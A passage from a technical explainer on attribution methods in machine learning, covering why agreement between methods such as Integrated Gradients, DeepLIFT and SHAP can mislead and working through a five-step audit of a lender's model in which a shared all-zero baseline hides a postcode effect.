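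AGREE's weights rest on the assumption that a method is more trustworthy when others agree with it. Suppose gradient times input, LRP and DeepLIFT give identical scores on a ReLU network because they share a formula. Suppose also that two other methods have an agreement of 0.3 with each of the three and with each other.

| Weighting | The three identical methods together | Each other method |
|---|---|---|
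| One vote per distinct formula | 33% | 33% |
| Plain average | 60% | 20% |
| Weight by average agreement with the others | 76% | 12% |

Each of the three identical methods has an average agreement of $(1+1+0.3+0.3)/4 = 0.65$, compared with 0.3 for each of the others. A plain average already counts the same evidence three times, and the consensus weights increase that imbalance. Adding a fourth method with the same formula would give that formula even more weight.

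Rieger and Hansen also tried a version that applies the idea to individual pixels. It divides each pixel's average score by the standard deviation between methods plus a constant, which gives more weight to pixels on which the methods agree. The constant was ten times the typical standard deviation, so typical disagreement lowers a pixel's score by only about 9% compared with full agreement. This may be why the version performed almost the same as the plain average.

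Some evidence supports distrusting a method that disagrees with the rest. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained language models on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so that no word or position should have mattered consistently. They compared six attribution methods and found that the one that differed most from the others was also the most biased towards particular words or positions. The same held for real sentences about causes and effects.

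It is reasonable to suspect an outlier when each method errs in its own way, as seems to have been the case there, but when most of the methods share a formula, the outlier may be the one to keep. On the two-unit ReLU network discussed earlier, four methods gave identical scores, and only occlusion captured the effect of the second unit.

Another option is to average explanations across models. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors that remain. When two features carry much the same information, the one an early tree happens to use can end up with most of the credit. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) counters this by averaging SHAP values over models that were deliberately made different, partly by restricting which features each can use. On synthetic data, it measures accuracy by how close the results are to a preset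 fair split of credit among correlated features. Such an average can show which features a range of good models would use, but an applicant refused a loan needs to know what the lender's own model used.

### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model instead of combining its explanations. Their method, PEAR, adds a reward for agreement to the training objective:

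$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\big[\mu\, s(E_1,E_2) + (1-\mu)\, p(E_1,E_2)\big].$$

Here $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the usual prediction loss, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the scores from two attribution methods. Their rank correlation is $s$ and their ordinary correlation is $p$. The setting $\lambda$ determines how much agreement counts, and $\mu$ divides the reward between the two correlations. (The published equation has a plus sign before the reward, which would penalise agreement.)

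They trained small neural networks on three tabular datasets, with the gradient and Integrated Gradients as the two methods. On new California Housing data, the share of feature pairs that these methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. The share also rose from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training. Two random rankings would agree on about 50%.

The next table shows test accuracy with $\lambda=0.5$ and $\mu=0.75$. The last column shows how much of the network's advantage over a linear model disappeared.

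| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary network | Trained for agreement | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% | 1% |
| California Housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% | 51% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% | 15% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues consider a loss of accuracy acceptable if the network still beats the linear model, as it does in all three rows. But when they rewarded only ordinary correlation on California Housing, accuracy fell to 80.3%, below the linear model's.

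### Simpler models or a spoiled signal

One possible reason for these results is that the networks became easier to explain. Training can bring the gradient and Integrated Gradients into agreement by making a network respond more linearly, because its gradient then varies less along the path from the baseline. Schwarzschild and colleagues fitted linear models to slices of the network's output and found that the fit improved as $\lambda$ rose. Other methods came to agree as well, which also suggests that the networks themselves changed.

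Alternatively, agreement may have stopped being informative once models were trained for it. Training rewards any change that makes the methods match, even if it makes them wrong in the same way. In the earlier probability model, a second method's agreement multiplied the odds that a feature matters by 4. If training makes that method copy the first one nine times out of ten regardless of the truth, its agreement multiplies the odds by only about 1.07.

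To check whether the explanations had become meaningless, Schwarzschild and colleagues doubled the number of features by adding random ones. They counted how often an explanation's top five features included at least one of the random ones. If the top five were picked by chance, this would happen more than 98% of the time.

Training for agreement lowered this rate in 12 of the 18 combinations of method and dataset. For SmoothGrad on Bank Marketing, it fell from 43.1% to 0.1%. The rate rose in five combinations, all on California Housing, where SHAP's rate went from 8.7% to 20.4%. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that training had not corrupted the explanations. The results do show that the explanations didn't generally turn into noise, but the test can't detect a useful feature that every method misses, or useful features ranked in the wrong order.

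A second experiment complicates the simpler-model explanation. Stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, also made the networks more linear but hardly increased agreement. This makes sense because methods can disagree even on a linear model like the investor's, where some rank features by weight and others by weight times value.

Those two kinds of method can agree more when the model relies mostly on one feature. In a linear model with two independent standard normal features, they rank the same feature first for 70% of inputs if one weight is twice the other, and for 94% if it is ten times the other. PEAR could therefore raise agreement by making a network depend on fewer features, but Schwarzschild and colleagues didn't test for this.

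The PEAR experiments suggest that the networks became simpler in some respects, but they don't show that the attributions became more faithful. Planting a feature that the network must use, then comparing the attributions with and without PEAR, would test faithfulness directly. Even if the attributions improved, agreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients would remain weak evidence for any particular explanation, because the networks were trained to produce that agreement.

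Other changes to training can raise agreement without rewarding it. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) added penalties on the internal representations of language models. Agreement between attribution methods rose, and performance stayed about the same. This increase is less suspect than PEAR's because the training objective didn't include agreement, but it doesn't establish that the explanations are right.

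### Finding regions where methods agree

GRANITE, the method by Herbinger and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged and divides the data into regions where two chosen explanations differ as little as possible. It grows a decision tree whose splits reduce the disagreement, then recomputes the explanations in each region using only that region's data as the reference.

In one of their examples, the model contains the term $3x_1x_2$, where $x_2$ is either 1 or −1. Over the full dataset, a method that gives $x_1$ full credit for the interaction disagrees with one that gives it none. But on the subset where $x_2=1$, the term is $3x_1$, and both methods give the same answer.

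Herbinger and colleagues also explained three kinds of model that predict hourly bicycle rentals. One important split separated working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon. After up to three levels of splits, only 2% to 16% of the original disagreement remained on test data not used to choose the regions.

This agreement is more informative than PEAR's because its cause is clear. If methods that treat interactions differently agree within a region, the model has little interaction there that could make their results differ. GRANITE can also reduce the problem of unrealistic inputs. When features are nearly uncorrelated within a region, shuffling one of them creates fewer impossible cases, and ordinary and restricted shuffling give similar results.

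But the regions also change the comparison. In the lender's original model, $x_1x_2 + 4x_3$, a region could contain only applicants who owe exactly two years' income. A suitable reference applicant has the same debt, no missed payments and a long credit history. For the refused applicant, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value now all assign 6 points to missed payments, 4 to the short history and 0 to debt. They agree because the region holds debt fixed, although with no debt the applicant would have had only 4 points. An explanation that didn't say how the region was chosen would therefore omit the effect of debt.

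Real debts vary continuously, so the lender would need many narrow regions to remove most of the disagreement. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly, and that a large number of regions is hard to interpret.

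## Checking an agreement in a model audit

If two attribution methods rank postcode first and a third ranks it last, the auditor has to spend time finding out why before approving the model. But if all three wrongly give postcode a score of zero, the auditor has no reason to look further, and the lender can go on refusing people because of their postcode after the audit has ruled it out as a factor.

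A rough calculation shows when an agreement is worth checking. In the earlier probability model, with a 0.15 chance of a shared failure, a feature that three methods all leave out still has a 0.21 probability of mattering. Suppose a check costs $c$ and would reveal a wrongly omitted feature half the time, and missing that error would cost $L$. The check is worth running if $0.21 \cdot 0.5 \cdot L > c$, which means $L$ must be more than about ten times $c$. Some of the checks below take only a few hours.

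Auditors already have a procedure for conflict. Sarpong and Commey propose four steps when two methods disagree:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare their baselines and the way they treat absent features.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with more samples or steps.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the earlier steps don't account for it.

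A disagreement between attribution methods can seemingly be informative about the model even when the methods make different assumptions. For example, occlusion and the Shapley value can disagree when features interact, and those interactions are part of the model. Still, holding the assumptions fixed is a good way to find the source of a disagreement. To test an agreement, an auditor should do the opposite and change the assumptions the methods share.

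### What recent guidance asks for

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) lists three measures against unexplainable systems: documentation, techniques such as LIME or SHAP, and statistical analysis of the outputs. The list doesn't include comparing one technique with another. One example of bias in the guidance is a system that approves a disproportionate number of loans to applicants from richer postcodes.

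*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, says that financial regulators may need to require a suite of explanation methods for a complex model, because different people need different explanations and a single method may not be informative enough. The paper lists five limitations of explanation techniques, including inaccuracy and instability, but errors shared by several techniques are not among them. A bank could therefore meet such a requirement with three methods that all use the same baseline.

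CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, advises banks to include SHAP and LIME tests in an independent review and to train staff on the limitations of these methods. An ISO/IEC technical specification (2025) describes explanation methods and gives guidance on where they apply. In medicine, Elangovan and Ting point out that US Food and Drug Administration guidance has no framework for resolving disagreements between attribution methods. They want companies to name the method behind any explanation they submit to a regulator.

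American credit rules come closest to addressing the choice of baseline. Shanklin and colleagues explain that the rules don't prescribe a method for selecting the reasons in a refusal letter. The official interpretation gives two examples. One compares the applicant with the average among people at or slightly above the passing score, and the other with the average among all applicants. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its circulars on applying the rules to complex algorithms, but the duty to give accurate reasons remains.

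### Three methods that give postcode a score of zero

Suppose a lender's small neural network uses three features: missed payments ($m$), debt in multiples of yearly income ($d$), and the part of the city in which the applicant's postcode lies ($z$, which is 0 for the north and 1 for the south). The network has learned

$$f(m,d,z) = 2m + d + \mathrm{ReLU}(d - 3z),$$

and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 8. The auditor doesn't know this formula. In the north, debt equal to one year's income costs 2 points. In the south it costs 1 point, until the total debt passes three years' income.

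A northern applicant has missed two payments and owes three years' income, so the model gives a score of 10 and the application is refused. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Kernel SHAP all attribute 4 points to missed payments, 6 to debt and 0 to postcode. The lender concludes that postcode did not affect the decision.

### Step 1: list the assumptions

Sarpong and Commey describe attribution methods by five choices, which the auditor fills in for each method.

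| Choice | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value function (what "absent" means) | not used | not used | absent features take their reference values |
| Reference (baseline) | all zeros | all zeros | all zeros |
| Path | straight line from the reference | not used | not used |
| Perturbation distribution | not used | not used | sets of absent features, with Shapley weights |
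| Propagation rule | ordinary gradient | Rescale rule | not used |

The three methods look different, but they share the same neutral-sounding reference, "all zeros". The auditor checks how the lender codes postcodes and finds that zero means the north, where the applicant lives. The reference and the applicant therefore have the same postcode value, so all three methods have to give postcode a score of zero.

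The scores show only that postcode doesn't account for the difference between this applicant and a northerner with no debt and no missed payments. The lender mistakenly generalized that to the whole decision.

A table like this depends on accurate records, but analysts often don't document default settings. It also lacks a row for what the scores explain. All three methods would have the same entry there, since each explains a difference from a reference.

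### Step 2: change the shared reference

The auditor reruns the methods with two other references. One changes only the postcode, and the other is an applicant the lender would barely approve. Each cell gives the scores for missed payments, debt and postcode, in that order.

| Reference ($m$, $d$, $z$) | Score of the reference | Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0), north | 0 | 4, 6, 0 | 4, 6, 0 |
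| (0, 0, 1), south | 0 | 4, 4.5, 1.5 | 4, 4.5, 1.5 |
| (3, 2, 1), south, just approved | 8 | −2, 1.75, 2.25 | −2, 1.5, 2.5 |

Changing the reference's postcode moves 1.5 points from debt to postcode, which is enough to reject the lender's claim. The three methods agree exactly with each other whichever row of zeros is the reference, so their agreement did not show that the choice of reference mattered.

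Postcode becomes the top reason under all three methods when the reference is the applicant who was only just approved. Shanklin and colleagues favour this kind of reference because a refusal letter should explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. The procedure they examined, from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, allows such a reference, but its published example uses a more favourable profile, set at the 75th percentile of each feature.

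A southern reference would likewise hide the effect of postcode for a southern applicant, so the auditor needs at least one reference from each area. The rankings can still mislead, because postcode ranks last even with the southern row of zeros as the reference, although moving this applicant to the south would lower the score by 3 points and reverse the decision.

Shanklin and colleagues give a similar example with four factors. A short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 points to each interacting factor, so a letter with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor would remove all 4 points. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the letter would give the applicant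 no reason to check it.

An auditor who changes the reference tests only that assumption. The result doesn't show whether Kernel SHAP's artificial applicants are realistic, or whether a share of the score is what the auditor needs to know.

### Step 3: compare with random copies

Next, the auditor replaces the network's weights with random numbers and runs the methods again with the original reference. All three methods give postcode a score of zero on every random copy, so their agreement on the trained network can't show what that network learned. This test would reveal the problem even if nobody had noticed how the lender codes postcodes.

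Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT also give identical scores for every other feature on every copy because the network has a single hidden layer, so they should count as one method.

The auditor has to examine the postcode scores separately. In Sarpong and Commey's sample report on a credit-risk model, the randomization test passes because the attributions for the trained and random models have a cosine similarity below 0.1. Random weights would also change the lender's scores for missed payments and debt, so such a test could pass even if the postcode score stayed at zero every time. Their sample model is made of decision trees, which have no network weights to randomize. For such a model, the auditor can shuffle the training labels and retrain it.

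With a southern reference, the postcode scores vary from one random copy to the next, so the reference no longer forces them to be zero. They could still be wrong on the trained network if training causes a failure such as saturation.

### Step 4: plant a reliance on postcode

To test whether the methods can detect reliance on postcode, the auditor needs a network that certainly relies on it. In a copy of the training data, they assign each person to the north or south at random, then mark every northerner as having defaulted and every southerner as having repaid. Only the area now predicts the outcome, so a network that is almost always right about new cases must be using it.

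Suppose 60 of 100 test applicants are from the north. With the all-zero reference, all three methods miss the planted feature for those 60 people. If the methods failed independently at that rate, all three would miss it for about 22 people. With one reference from each area, every applicant differs from at least one reference, so the methods could find the feature in every case.

The methods could succeed on this copy and still fail on the lender's network, because the area affects the score by itself in the copy but matters only for people with debts in the original. The auditor could plant that pattern too, by marking only northerners with debts as having defaulted. A planted test has to match the problem the auditor suspects, as Sarpong and Commey warn, and an auditor won't plant a kind of reliance they haven't thought of.

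### Step 5: query matched applicants

The most direct test is to change only the applicant's postcode to a southern one and run the lender's model again. The score falls from 10 to 7, and the lender would approve the application. With the northern postcode, the applicant would have to repay debt equal to a year's income to be approved.

To keep the comparison realistic, the auditor should look in the lender's records for southern applicants with similar debts and missed payments. One pair can disprove the claim that postcode never matters, but supporting that claim takes many pairs. If postcode has an effect in 1% of pairs, the auditor would need about 300 random pairs for a 95% chance of finding one.

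The pairs should include people with debts. Postcode makes no difference to people without debts, so an auditor who tested only those people would wrongly clear the model. If the lender reveals only its decisions, the pairs should also have scores close to the limit, because moving south lowers a score by at most 3 points and can't reverse a refusal with a score above 11.

This test can still miss a proxy for postcode. If the network also received the bank branch where the person applied, changing only the postcode might leave the score the same, because the branch provides much of the same information. The auditor would have to change both, which tests whether the network uses location, not whether it uses the postcode column.

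### Access and cost

| Step | Shared failure it can expose | What it can miss | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the assumptions | A shared formula or baseline | Undocumented settings | Software settings and data coding | A few hours, no model runs |
| 2. Change the reference | A baseline that hides a feature | Unrealistic inputs, a shared definition of importance | Queries for Kernel SHAP, the network itself for the others | One run per method and reference |
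| 3. Use random copies | Scores that don't depend on the weights | Failures that training creates | The architecture and permission to load new weights | One run per method and copy |
| 4. Plant a feature | Any failure that hides the planted reliance | Other kinds of reliance | Training code and data | At least one training run |
| 5. Query matched applicants | A wrong conclusion about those applicants, whatever the cause | Proxies, and people unlike those tested | Queries and real records | Two queries per pair |

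The amount of computation varies a lot between methods. DeepLIFT needs about one pass through the network, while Integrated Gradients needs one for each step along its path, and Sarpong and Commey use 200 steps in an example. Their sample credit report has 14 columns, so calculating exact Shapley values by trying every combination takes $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ model runs, which is why Kernel SHAP usually samples combinations.

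An auditor who can only query the model should start by comparing matched applicants, which takes little work and directly addresses the question about postcode. The other steps matter because the lender will use the same attribution methods in thousands of letters about many features, and no auditor can query every feature for every applicant. Sarpong and Commey also report that developers can build models that mislead attribution methods, so an auditor shouldn't clear a model on attributions alone.

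### Reporting an agreement

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for any study that uses attributions:

- For the question, report the model and the exact output, what counts as a feature and how the scores were processed for display, and the reference.
- For the method, report what absence means, the path or sampling scheme, the mathematical properties the method satisfies, and the approximation error.
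- For the evidence, report a randomization test, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the failures known to affect the method in that setting.

The checklist is a proposal, not an established standard. It works well for one method at a time, but the lender could complete it three times without anyone noticing that all three reports used the same reference. An agreement between methods needs its own short form, filled in here for the postcode audit.

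| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Postcode plays no part in this refusal |
| All methods run | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Kernel SHAP |
| Shared assumptions | All-zero reference, which has the applicant's postcode value |
| Result after changing the reference's postcode | Postcode rises from 0 to 1.5 points |
| Agreement on random copies | All three methods give 0 every time |
| Planted feature | All three methods miss it for the same 60 of 100 people |
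| Matched applicant | Score falls from 10 to 7, and the refusal becomes an approval |
| Conclusion | The claim is false |

The form must list all the methods run because an analyst can always find some agreement by running enough of them. If five methods each give a yes-or-no result on whether postcode matters, at least three must agree. Elangovan and Ting warn of similar selective reporting in medical imaging, where a developer could publish the heat-map method that makes a network look stable and omit the one that doesn't.

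If the claim had survived the checks, the conclusion would still need to state their limits. It could read, "Postcode scored close to zero under two distinct methods, with references from both areas. The methods detected a planted postcode effect. Changing the postcode altered none of the decisions in 300 matched pairs, but we did not test for proxies."
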